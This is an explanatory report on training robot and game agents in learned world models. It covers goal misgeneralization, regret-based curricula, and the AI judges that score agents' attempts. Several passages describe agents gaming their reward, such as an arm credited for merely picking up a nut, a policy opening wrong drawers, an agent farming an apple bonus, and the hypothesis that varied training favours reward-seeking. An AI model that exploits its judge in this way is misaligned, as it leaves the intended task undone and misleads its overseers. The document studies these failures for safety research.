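Goal misgeneralization became much rarer in CoinRun when 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level. Varying the goal's position helped less in a maze experiment, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents with cheese in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region where it could appear. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

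The 100,000 levels in the replication differed in their layouts and enemies, but this variety did not help. Unlimited generated kitchens would not help either if every cup were red, because the agent could learn to pursue red objects instead of cups.

### Average loss and maximum regret

Ordinary training does little to correct a mistake that rarely lowers the agent's score. Suppose "get the coin" and "run right" require different behavior in 1 percent of levels, and running right loses 1 point in each of them. The average loss is then 0.01 points per level. If training stops once the policy is within 0.02 points of the best possible average, it can stop while the agent's goal is still to run right rather than to get the coin.

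Regret measures the loss in one world at a time. If J(π, w) is the average return of policy π in world w, its regret there is

G(π, w) = max over π′ of J(π′, w) − J(π, w)

which is the best achievable return minus the return the agent gets. For the agent that runs right, regret is 0 in 99 percent of levels and 1 in the rest, so its maximum regret is 1. A program that looks for high regret will keep choosing levels with the coin elsewhere. If they come to make up half of the practice levels, the average loss there rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and the policy has a strong reason to change.

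*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves general versions of both points. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of training levels distinguish the two goals, and training may stop once the average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no greater than ε, training may stop at some policy that pursues the wrong goal. By contrast, a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible falls at most ε short of the best average return after deployment, on any mix of the same levels. The first result shows only that a bad policy can pass, not that training will find it. The second assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in and that the search for high-regret levels is perfect, though a slightly imperfect search weakens the guarantee only slightly.

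### One round of PAIRED

In practice, something has to build the high-regret levels. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method called PAIRED that trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the developers want to train, the antagonist is a second agent, and the designer builds the levels. In a maze game, one round works like this:

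1. The designer places the starting point, the goal and then the walls, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the finished maze several times.
3. The antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score serves as an estimate of the protagonist's regret. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.7.
4. The designer and the antagonist each receive a reward of 0.7, the protagonist receives −0.7, and all three networks are updated.

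If PAIRED's designer walls off the goal, the protagonist and the antagonist both score 0 and the designer gets no reward. A designer rewarded only for the protagonist's failure would wall off the goal every time. When faster solutions score higher, PAIRED's designer gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

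Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on hand-built mazes. In the hardest one, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 18 percent of trials. Agents trained on random mazes never reached it, and neither did agents trained on mazes from a designer rewarded for their failures. In a labyrinth, the success rates were 40 percent for PAIRED, 0 percent for random mazes and 10 percent for the designer rewarded for failures.

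These tests measure how well agents navigate, not whether they have learned the right goal. The regret estimate in step 3 can also fail to detect a wrong goal. In CoinRun, if the protagonist and the antagonist both run right and miss the coin in the middle of the level, the estimated regret is zero. Similarly, disagreement among copies of a world model can't reveal an error that all the copies share.

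### How well regret corrects the goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested regret-based training on goal misgeneralization, using three games in which a mouse moves through a maze. In each game, most training levels reward the right and wrong goals equally, and a small share distinguishes the two. The researchers varied this share from one level in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents only on levels that distinguish the goals.

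| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that random sampling needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third game, the mouse gets a reward for opening chests, and the wrong goal is collecting keys it doesn't need. The 10 percent figures also show that the 2 percent that worked in CoinRun isn't a general rule.

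Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random sampling with two methods that keep a stock of high-regret levels for further practice. Robust prioritized level replay can reuse only levels it has already drawn at random. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels in its stock. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but ACCEL could make many variants of any distinguishing level it drew.

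When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal if 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing, while random sampling needed 10 percent. The best combination was ACCEL with an exact calculation of each level's highest possible return. Agents trained this way learned the right goal in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000.

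The best possible return can be calculated exactly in a small maze but not in a generated kitchen, so the more realistic versions estimated it as the highest return from any attempt so far. In keys and chests, this made ACCEL worse than random sampling. Suppose a level has three chests, but the mouse spends its time on keys and has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, the estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, while the true regret is 2. The program then drops the level, although the mouse needs levels like it. An agent that runs past coins is easier to correct because it sometimes hits one by accident, which shows that a higher score was possible.

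When no distinguishing levels existed, replay alone could not prevent goal misgeneralization. ACCEL still could if its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese. The methods need some way to reach distinguishing levels, but nobody has to identify those levels for them.

### A curriculum inside a learned world model

These mazes came from programs with exact rules. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) applied a similar curriculum inside a learned world model. They used seven games from Procgen, the collection that includes CoinRun. For each game, they recorded a million steps of expert, half-trained and random agents playing 200 levels. They trained a world model and a reward model on the recordings, then froze both.

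The curriculum doesn't design new levels. Each item in its stock is a recorded starting frame and a rollout length. Half the time, the agent practices from an item in the stock. Otherwise, it starts from a random frame and continues for a random length, between 5 and 22 steps. Each rollout gets a score based on

δ = reward + value estimate after the step − value estimate before it

The score adds up the positive values of δ and ignores the negative ones, so it is high when the agent does better than its value estimate. If the estimate is 2 and the agent then gets a coin worth 10, which ends the episode, δ is 8. If the agent falls into lava instead, δ is −2 and counts as 0.

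Güzel and colleagues then tested the agents in the actual games, on levels outside the 200. The middle column shows the results for agents that practiced in the same world model with random starts and lengths.

| Game | Best method without a world model | Random practice in the world model | Curriculum in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
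| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Random practice in the world model was barely better than training without one, and in two games it was slightly worse. Nearly all of the improvement came from choosing what to practice. Each average covers only three training runs, but the curriculum did better in all seven games. Part of the benefit may come from longer rollouts, which the curriculum began to prioritize in CoinRun after about 4 million of the 5 million training steps.

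In standard CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end, so an agent could score just as well by simply running right. The agent's score therefore doesn't show that it was pursuing the coin. Nobody seems to have repeated the moved-coin test on an agent trained this way.

The scoring rule might not help correct a wrong goal either. If an agent always runs past a coin, its value estimate comes to predict no reward, the agent never does better than that estimate, and the level gets a low score. Accidental successes would help too, but the rule is better suited to finding skills the agent is just beginning to learn than goals it has missed entirely.

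### More worlds and better-chosen worlds

Two projects from 2026 provide evidence on variety and targeting in 3D worlds. Both use conventional engines, which store every object instead of generating the world frame by frame, so the results don't include the effects of a world model's errors.

In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), an AI coding agent writes city scenes for the game engine Unreal Engine 5, and a second agent learns to navigate them. The second agent is a Qwen3.5 language model that learns by writing down lessons from its attempts, while its weights stay fixed. To isolate the effect of variety, the developers kept the number of practice episodes at 200 and spread them over 1 to 30 worlds. For the largest model, success in test worlds rose by 5.5 percentage points. That is a modest gain for thirty times as many worlds, and with 329 held-out test episodes, some of it could be chance.

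A curriculum had a larger effect. The coding agent raised the difficulty by lengthening routes and adding obstacles whenever the learner passed a threshold. Success on a separate navigation benchmark reached 90 percent, compared with 72 percent after practice at one fixed difficulty and 50 percent without practice. The fixed difficulty was fairly low, the fourth of eight levels, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from raising the difficulty at the right times and how much came from practicing in harder worlds.

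Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, instead choose worlds based on a particular agent's weaknesses. Their system, WEDGE, runs a trained navigation agent in procedurally generated houses and gives a language model descriptions of 15 successes and 15 failures. The language model proposes a measurable feature that might explain the difference, and the system checks it on the full set of attempts. One agent, Uni-NaVid, did much worse when it had to walk a large part of the route before its target came into view. Its success rate was 37 percentage points lower in the third of episodes where this part was largest than in the third where it was smallest. Another agent, trained with DD-PPO, mainly had trouble with targets that were hard to see.

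WEDGE then moves the target, changes the starting point or generates a new house to produce more episodes that test that weakness. It runs the agent five times in each episode and keeps those where the agent succeeds two or three times. Uni-NaVid trains on its own successful attempts from these episodes.

| Uni-NaVid's practice | Success in generated houses (%) | Success in scans of real buildings (%) |
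|---|---|---|
| None beyond its original training | 51.6 | 69.2 |
| Random episodes | 46.6 | 67.1 |
| Episodes it had previously failed | 53.1 | 69.0 |
| WEDGE, two rounds | 55.7 | 73.4 |

Each method used the same number of practice attempts. Random practice made the agent worse, probably because the generated houses differ from the scans it originally learned from. Practice on earlier failures helped only in the generated houses, while WEDGE also improved performance in the scans. Targeting a specific weakness, as WEDGE does, apparently works better than just adding worlds, even hard ones.

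WEDGE was built to improve skills, and its filter could make it harder to correct an agent's goal. An agent that always runs past the coin in some level fails all five attempts, so the filter would discard the level as too hard. A developer can't tell from a low success rate alone whether an agent is unable to do a task or is trying to do something else. The developer could find out by watching where the agent goes or, if it follows instructions, by telling it to fetch the thing it ignored.

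### Rare cases in generated worlds

Genie's advantage is that a developer can describe in words a case that shows which of two similar rules an agent has learned. For example, Waymo uses Genie to simulate an elephant on the road. This separates "stop for anything large in the way" from "stop for cars and people", two rules that agree on almost every recorded drive. A fleet of cars could drive for years without recording an elephant, and no robotics team would put one in traffic as a test. Developers can also type such an event into a running Genie 3 world after a policy has settled into ordinary driving.

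Someone still has to think of unusual cases like the elephant. An automatic designer could in principle write the prompts and keep those that produce high regret, but the search would be much more expensive than in a maze. ACCEL succeeded with one distinguishing level in 100,000 because generating maze levels takes almost no compute. At Genie 4's list price of about $6.05 a minute, generating 100,000 one-minute worlds would cost about $605,000, for perhaps one useful case. Using a language model to propose the cases likely to matter, as WEDGE does, seems far more practical than random search.

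The world model must then simulate the case correctly. Genie can generate an elephant because its training video presumably included elephants, but it probably included few standing in front of an approaching car. If generated elephants step aside whenever the car creeps forward during training, the policy learns to creep forward. The same error is tolerable when a designer is only testing whether the car stops, because the policy has already passed or failed by the time the elephant moves.

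The reward also has to be correct in the rare case, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is. That assumption may not hold for a reward model that learned from the same recordings as the world model. In standard CoinRun recordings, touching the coin and reaching the right end always happen together. If a designer paints a coin into the middle of a starting frame, the reward model may give nothing for touching it and 10 points for reaching the end of the level. The agent would then get more practice in the wrong goal from a level meant to correct it.

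In a learned world model, a regret-based curriculum can also favor a world just because it is wrong. Suppose that in one generated kitchen, cups slip out of a proper grip but jump into a gripper that closes beside them. A policy that grips properly scores 0, and one that exploits the jump scores 1. The first policy's regret is 1, the maximum, so the curriculum would keep returning to this kitchen until the policy learned the exploit. The score used by Güzel and colleagues has a similar weakness, since surprisingly good outcomes raise it, and a cup jumping into the gripper is one. None of these projects measured how often this happens.

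A penalty for uncertainty, like the one in MOPO, would steer the curriculum away from some of these kitchens. But the distinguishing cases are often missing from the recordings, so the model is uncertain about them too. A penalty strong enough to exclude the jumping cups might also exclude the blue cup and the red knife. For a robot arm, the best solution is probably to put a blue cup and a red knife on a real table and record a few dozen attempts, but that doesn't work for the elephant.

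### Variety and reward-seeking

An agent trained in accurate and varied worlds might still learn a goal that nobody wants. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

Training in a greater variety of worlds could favor reward-seeking because it reduces the reinforcement for habits that work in only one world. Suppose training consists of 10,000 updates. With 10 worlds, a habit that is rewarded in only one of them is reinforced by about 1,000 updates. With 1,000 worlds, it is reinforced by about 10. A strategy that is rewarded in every world, such as reward-seeking, is reinforced by all 10,000 in both cases. In a toy model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, and each tenfold drop in its initial rate can be offset by multiplying the variety of worlds by a roughly constant factor.

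How much this matters depends on the agent. A small network that moves one arm may be unable to represent "whatever the grader rewards". But Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew in a language model, the kind of network that SIMA 2 builds on. Nobody seems to have tested the hypothesis on an embodied agent. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. This framework could help researchers test such arguments quantitatively.

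The calculation doesn't favor reward-seeking over the intended goal, because getting the coin is also rewarded in every world. The two strategies differ only where the reward is wrong, for example where a Gemini judge gives a high score to a video in which the agent only appears to have found the lollipop. Adding more worlds with correct rewards can't separate them. Neither can a curriculum that calculates regret from the same scores, because where the judge can be fooled, an agent that fools it has zero regret, while one that actually looks for the lollipop has some.

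## Rewards and human judgment as means of shaping behavior

A world model can generate a kitchen scene in which a robot lifts a cup, drops it or knocks over a child, but it does not rate these outcomes. A separate judge scores each rollout, and the policy update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Generated video has no built-in reward function, which *WorldGym* (2025) lists among the major bottlenecks to using it as a simulator, so the judge has to work from the images. The judge can be a small classifier that detects success, a vision-language model (a general model that takes images and text and responds in text), or a person.

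### Three kinds of judge

A small classifier can detect success on a narrow set of tasks. For *GroundedDream*, Liu and colleagues trained one per real-robot task on video labeled with whether and when the task had succeeded. They then froze each classifier and used it for every policy and world model in the comparison. *WMPO* (2025) also uses a trained reward model, which gives each imagined rollout a 0 or a 1, and *WoVR* has a similar classifier. These classifiers take little compute to run, but someone has to label outcomes for each new set of tasks. A classifier trained only to detect lifted cups also has not learned to lower the score when the robot breaks a glass on the way.

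A vision-language model takes the task as a sentence, so it can score tasks that nobody has labeled. A Gemini model scores SIMA 2's attempts this way. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy practice in a video world model and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each rollout had completed the task. On a physical arm, the policy's success rate rose from 4 to 72 percent for putting an eggplant in a sink and from 40 to 58 percent for opening a drawer, but stayed at 62 percent for closing the drawer. The practice tasks included none of these, so yes-or-no judgments from a general model can evidently improve a policy a lot.

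People are slower but more reliable judges. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a physical robot arm on two tasks with rewards from three judges. The experiment used no world model, so simulator errors don't explain the differences in results.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey placed on towel (%) | Drawer opened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5 | 10 |
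| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| A person | 75 | 90 |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so chance could explain the gap between RoboReward and the person, but not the gap between the person and Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google built for robotics.

RoboReward 8B is a vision-language model that Lee and colleagues trained further on about 45,000 scored robot episodes. Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the team created failures by cutting some videos short and pairing others with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial failure when the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. Training a smaller version without these examples raised its average error on a five-point scale from 0.85 to 1.45.

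Developers can also combine human and model judgments. In *VLAW*, people record whether each real attempt succeeded, and a vision-language model learns from their labels. The system accepts a generated rollout as a success only if the model's probability for "yes" exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more false successes but also more true ones.

### ReQueST

All these judges score behavior after a policy has produced it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed having people judge behavior that has not happened yet. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

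1. Record some behavior in the environment and train a generative model on it. The model covers both the starting states and what follows each action.
2. Use the model to produce hypothetical trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions that may never have occurred.
3. Ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train several copies of a reward model on the labels, then return to step 2 until the person is satisfied with the reward model's predictions.
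5. Let an agent act in the environment, using the generative model and the reward model to plan.

The generative model would produce mostly ordinary behavior if the developers just sampled from it. ReQueST instead searches for the trajectory τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J measures how useful a label would be, p(τ) is how likely the trajectory is according to the generative model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J, each of which produces a different kind of trajectory:

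- Trajectories on which the copies of the reward model disagree most, because a label there is likely to change the predictions.
- Trajectories with the highest predicted reward. Some of these will be bad behavior that the reward model wrongly scores as good.
- Trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which give the person unsafe states to confirm or correct.
- Trajectories that differ most from those already labeled.

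Searching for the behavior with the highest predicted reward is much like what training does when it exploits a judge's errors. In ReQueST, a person can correct the result while the behavior is still hypothetical.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods collected labels only for behavior from the training environment, where the agent rarely got near the trap, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed this test to favor questions about hypothetical behavior. They also used programs in place of human users to label each state from the true reward, so no label was careless or inconsistent.

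### People teaching an agent to avoid a cliff

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people and a 3D world. The agent had to eat three apples on a platform without falling off, using only a first-person camera view. Twenty contractors, told to stay away from the edge, explored the platform for a total of 160 hours, and the team trained a simulator on their recordings.

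Judging the agent's behavior took only ten more hours. A contractor watched short generated clips and drew a curve under each one to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and another 200 came from searches for the highest or lowest predicted reward. The finished agent planned its moves by comparing 128 random action sequences in the simulator and carrying out the first half of the best one.

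An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning fell off the edge more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of which contractors caused by accident while making the recordings. However, the ReQueST agent was less capable, eating two apples on average while the ordinary agent ate all three.

In a second version, two red blocks stood on the platform, and the distance between them determined the agent's reward. The ordinary agent learned to push the blocks apart, which set its reward permanently high, and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because its reward came from a model of the contractors' judgments.

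But Rahtz and colleagues introduced a loophole of their own. Their reward for being close to an apple would have made the agent stand beside it forever, so they added a bonus for eating it. The bonus applied when the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and then quickly fell below 0.1, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

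The simulator's flaws also affected the labels. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and contractors had instructions to give a neutral score when a clip was too blurry to follow. Current world models produce much clearer video, which should be easier for people to judge. Recent projects have mostly kept the learned simulator and replaced the person with an automatic judge, as Sharma and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This saves a lot of labor, but unlike ReQueST, their method only scores the rollouts the policy produces and does not search for behavior that fools the judge.

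### How automatic judges fail

The simplest failure is rewarding an agent for a task it has not completed. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with a vision-language model as the only source of reward. The model often reported success as soon as the arm picked up the nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

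They reduced the problem by having a second model rewrite the instruction until the judge's answers matched the labels on a few demonstrations. Their formula for choosing an instruction weights avoiding false successes 100 times as heavily as recognizing real ones. This makes sense because a policy can learn from occasional rewards, but it will learn to repeat a false success once it has found one.

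Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, found similar behavior across 40 tasks that robots learned from scratch. With GPT-5 as the judge, the robots reached at least 50 percent success on 7 tasks, and with Gemini 3 Pro on 5. In most of the failures with these general models, the policy had found behavior that raised the predicted progress without solving the task. The judges missed brief events, misread objects that were partly out of view, and gave credit when a task only looked nearly finished, for example when the gripper was close to its target. With a model that Schroeder and colleagues trained to judge robot video, the robots reached the same level on 24 tasks. When that model was trained only on expert demonstrations, policies exploited its errors much more often. World models similarly become overoptimistic when their recordings contain few failures. GPT-5 and Gemini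 3 Pro date from 2025, and the latest general models may well be better judges.

Failures are harder to notice when the policy also improves at its task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a reward model for robot video. Success rose from 17 to 27 percent, but the share of attempts in which the arm failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, from 14 to 25 percent. Training on the simulator's own record of success produced a similar improvement with almost no increase in wrong drawers.

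On average, Robometer gave 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to attempts that opened the wrong drawer, and 0.32 to all attempts together. The remaining failures must therefore have averaged only about 0.18. Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result for training that balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the rollout's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If every rollout earned its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 percent and wrong drawers from 14 to 23 percent. Both grow at the expense of attempts that achieve nothing. Robometer did not have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen.

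The usual accuracy test would have missed this. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer ranked the success higher 85 percent of the time, because most failures were obvious. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54 percent of the time. The error also carried over to a physical arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24 percent of 120 attempts after training with Robometer, compared with 8 percent before training and 10 percent after training on true success.

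Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models generally train better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The drawer result fits this finding, since the policy trained with Robometer did get better at its task. But a reward model's average accuracy doesn't show which unwanted behaviors the policy learns as it improves.

Luo and colleagues propose a check that needs only attempts by the untrained policy. A person or a program labels each type of failure, and the developers compare its average reward with that of the attempts it could replace. A failure that scores higher will probably become more common during training. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. It should work just as well on generated rollouts, provided that someone has thought to look for the failure.

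Their repair is harder to apply in Genie because it requires a simulator that stores each object's position. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position, rendered the images again and scored the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned almost no extra reward.

In a generated world, the judge also has to recognize impossible frames. *DreamTrue* (2026) trained a model to detect such defects and compared it with human judgments of 4,893 clips. The model was right 97 percent of the time about the robot's body, but 79 percent about objects and 83 percent about interactions between them. It therefore most often misses object defects, such as a cup that jumps, which a policy could exploit.

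Using a judge to improve the world model carries a related risk. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video generator to solve mazes with a vision-language model as the judge, and the generator learned to exploit the judge's errors. If the same judge then scored a policy in that world model, the generated frames might already exploit those errors. This is a reason to use different judges for training the world model and scoring the policy, although nobody seems to have measured the effect.

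### People who do not react

Google DeepMind advertises that characters in Genie 4 move and behave naturally, though it lists interactions among several independent agents as unsolved. It does not report how often a character reacts to being pushed or blocked, so any conclusion about training is an inference.

Suppose a robot that acts ten times a second has to carry a cup across a kitchen. Pushing past a person takes 4 seconds, and walking around them takes 6. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per action, pushing past has a return of 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, and walking around has a return of 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. If the simulated person doesn't stumble or object, the generated video shows a robot delivering a cup quickly. A judge that only checks whether the cup arrived will score it as a success, and training will favor pushing.

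A designer could subtract a penalty whenever someone appears to be hurt. If the character reacts to one push in ten, and the judge relies on the reaction, the penalty has to be greater than about 1.2 to make walking around the character worthwhile. If the character never reacts, no penalty is large enough. The failure would also be hard to detect from success rates, because the policy carries cups very well.

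Genie 4's safety measures could make this worse. DeepMind says they are meant to prevent harmful content but doesn't specify whether that includes injuries. If it does, a robot in a generated world could hit someone hard enough to knock over a real person, and the simulated person might stay on their feet.

The better solution is to judge the contact instead of the reaction. A person watching the clip knows that a robot shouldn't walk into people, even if the character in the video seems not to mind. A vision-language model may know this too, but the designer has to ask it whether the robot touched or blocked anyone, not just whether it finished the task. A rule against contact can also be too strict. Luo and colleagues tried canceling the reward whenever the arm moved an object that the instruction didn't name, but this failed because successful attempts often nudged other drawers. A robot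 that loses its whole reward for brushing against a sleeve may learn to stay out of occupied rooms.

Genie 4's characters can also talk to the player, so a designer could use them as a source of feedback. A character could ask for tea and thank the robot for bringing it, thousands of times a day. But the thanks would be another prediction of the world model, and a policy might learn to produce it by holding any cup, even an empty one, up to a character's face. It seems safer to use generated people to create the situation and have real people judge a sample of the clips.

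### Caution when the consequences are wrong

Rewards can teach an agent to avoid a harm even if that harm never appears in its simulated world. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new simulator on the rest and collected new judgments. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. Contractors had given the lowest score for getting too close to the edge, so the agent could learn to stay away from it even if the simulator didn't correctly predict what happens beyond it.

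The same approach could help the arm that learned to snatch at cups because its world showed most failures as successes. Snatching was worth about 0.81 and the careful approach 0.72. A penalty of 0.1 for approaching a cup fast would reverse the order, although the generated cups would still hardly ever fall. But the penalty only affects speed, so if a loose grip also works in the generated world, the arm may learn to approach slowly and grip loosely. A designer could also reward a firm grip, but would first have to know that the grip was a problem.

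Some dangers arise without a warning that a judge could penalize. Rahtz and colleagues mention a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe situation can become unsafe almost instantly. They suggest training the simulator on plastic cups and hoping that it generalizes, or relying on the agent to stay close to behavior that people scored well. Their method also depends on people recognizing unsafe situations, but nobody can see from a clip that the floor is slippery or that a closed cup is full of hot tea. For these dangers, the designer needs recordings of real spills, preferably with plastic cups and cold water, because scoring the generated video can't supply the missing information.

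## Testing dispositions before the agent leaves the simulator

A robot policy that never spills anything in a generated kitchen may have learned to carry cups carefully, or it may have practiced in a kitchen where cups hardly ever spill. Its developers need to find out which before the robot enters somebody's home. In a generated world, they can safely test how it acts when a knife is next to a child's hand. The test is useful only if the policy would act the same way in a real kitchen, and most researchers have compared only success rates between generated and real settings.

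### Gemini Robotics policies in a Veo simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes one of the most thorough attempts at this kind of testing. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned Veo 2, Google's video generator, on recordings of robots. The model takes the current images and a sequence of upcoming arm positions, and generates what the robot's four cameras would record next. The policy uses these images to choose its next movements, and the loop runs for eight seconds.

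The team tested eight versions of a vision-language-action model that controls a two-armed robot called ALOHA 2. The tests covered five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. People judged each generated video as a success or a failure, and the team ran the same combinations on real robots. These runs and later tests took more than 1,600 real trials.

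The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and the predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones, though they were lower. To measure ranking errors, the team used the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · [the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order]

Here n is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. Suppose three policies succeed 80, 60 and 50 percent of the time on the real robot, and 40, 20 and 30 percent in the simulator. The simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.07. This is a good score, although every predicted success rate is far too low. A team can use such a simulator to help pick the best of several policies, but not to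 estimate how often that policy will fail.

The team then used an image editor to add a colored cloth, a stuffed animal or an unfamiliar object to the scenes, and built matching scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that stuffed animals would hurt performance least and having to handle a new object would hurt it most. The MMRV was 0.06, and the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predicted and real rates lie on a rising straight line, was 0.86. Both figures are quite uncertain because they come from only a handful of conditions.

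The videos also showed the policy going for a banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl. The Gemini Robotics Team traced a significant share of the policy's failures with unfamiliar objects to this tendency to go for familiar ones instead.

To look for unsafe behavior, the team generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed any scene where the image or the request alone revealed the danger. In one remaining scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand as it reached. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

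This is good evidence that a generated scene can reveal a real danger before anyone gets hurt. However, the examples were selected, and the team doesn't report how many generated dangers failed to appear on the real robot or how many real dangers the simulator missed. The second number matters more for safety. The simulator also had trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

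### Steering toward failure

A world model can generate many futures from the same actions, but an ordinary rollout shows only one. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans and the beans spill one time in fifty, most rollouts will show no spill. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to search for the bad outcomes.

Seo and colleagues use diffusion models, which turn random noise into video as Genie 2 does. In these models, the same noise always produces the same video if the camera history and the robot's actions stay fixed, so choosing the noise amounts to choosing the future. They start with random noise, generate a video and ask a vision-language model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the beans have spilled. The score is

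C = log p(yes) − log p(no)

They then estimate which small change to the noise would raise the score, make that change and generate the video again. They repeat this 10 times for robot arms and 20 times for driving.

An unrestricted search would soon reach noise unlike any the model had trained on, and the video would turn into nonsense. Seo and colleagues therefore add penalties that keep the noise typical. For Ctrl-World, the robot model they use, the noise is a vector of 57,600 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The length of such a vector is almost always within about two units of √57,600 = 240, so they penalize any other length. They also penalize correlations between the numbers, as well as patterns that make some spatial frequencies stronger than others.

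The first test of the penalties used a toy car whose steering reversed at random in a fifth of its steps. For this car, it was possible to calculate which action sequences might really take it into a forbidden area. The steered model detected these sequences reliably and raised few false alarms, but without the penalties it raised many. In the robot videos, steering produced spills from an open bag of coffee beans but not from a closed bag or from an open bag of sticky candy.

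Seo and colleagues collected 100 failed attempts for six tasks with a robot arm and had the world model generate video from the starting images and recorded actions. Without steering, the model showed 54 percent of these attempts as failures; with steering, it showed 94 percent. Steering also made the model show some successful attempts as failures. Seo and colleagues suggest that those attempts may have been risky and succeeded by luck, but some of the predicted failures could also be false alarms.

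They used the results to improve the vision-language-action model π0.5. It learned from 40 successful demonstrations per task, but demonstrations that steering could turn into failures got a tenth of the usual weight. The resulting policy succeeded in 71 percent of attempts, compared with 39 percent for one trained with equal weight on every demonstration. Each policy made 20 attempts per task, so a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance.

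"Plausible" here means likely according to the world model. Seo and colleagues tried to steer a driving model toward a crash, but the model hadn't been trained on collisions and couldn't produce one. In one example, the other car disappeared. The penalties also won't prevent a cup from jumping into the gripper if generated cups often do that.

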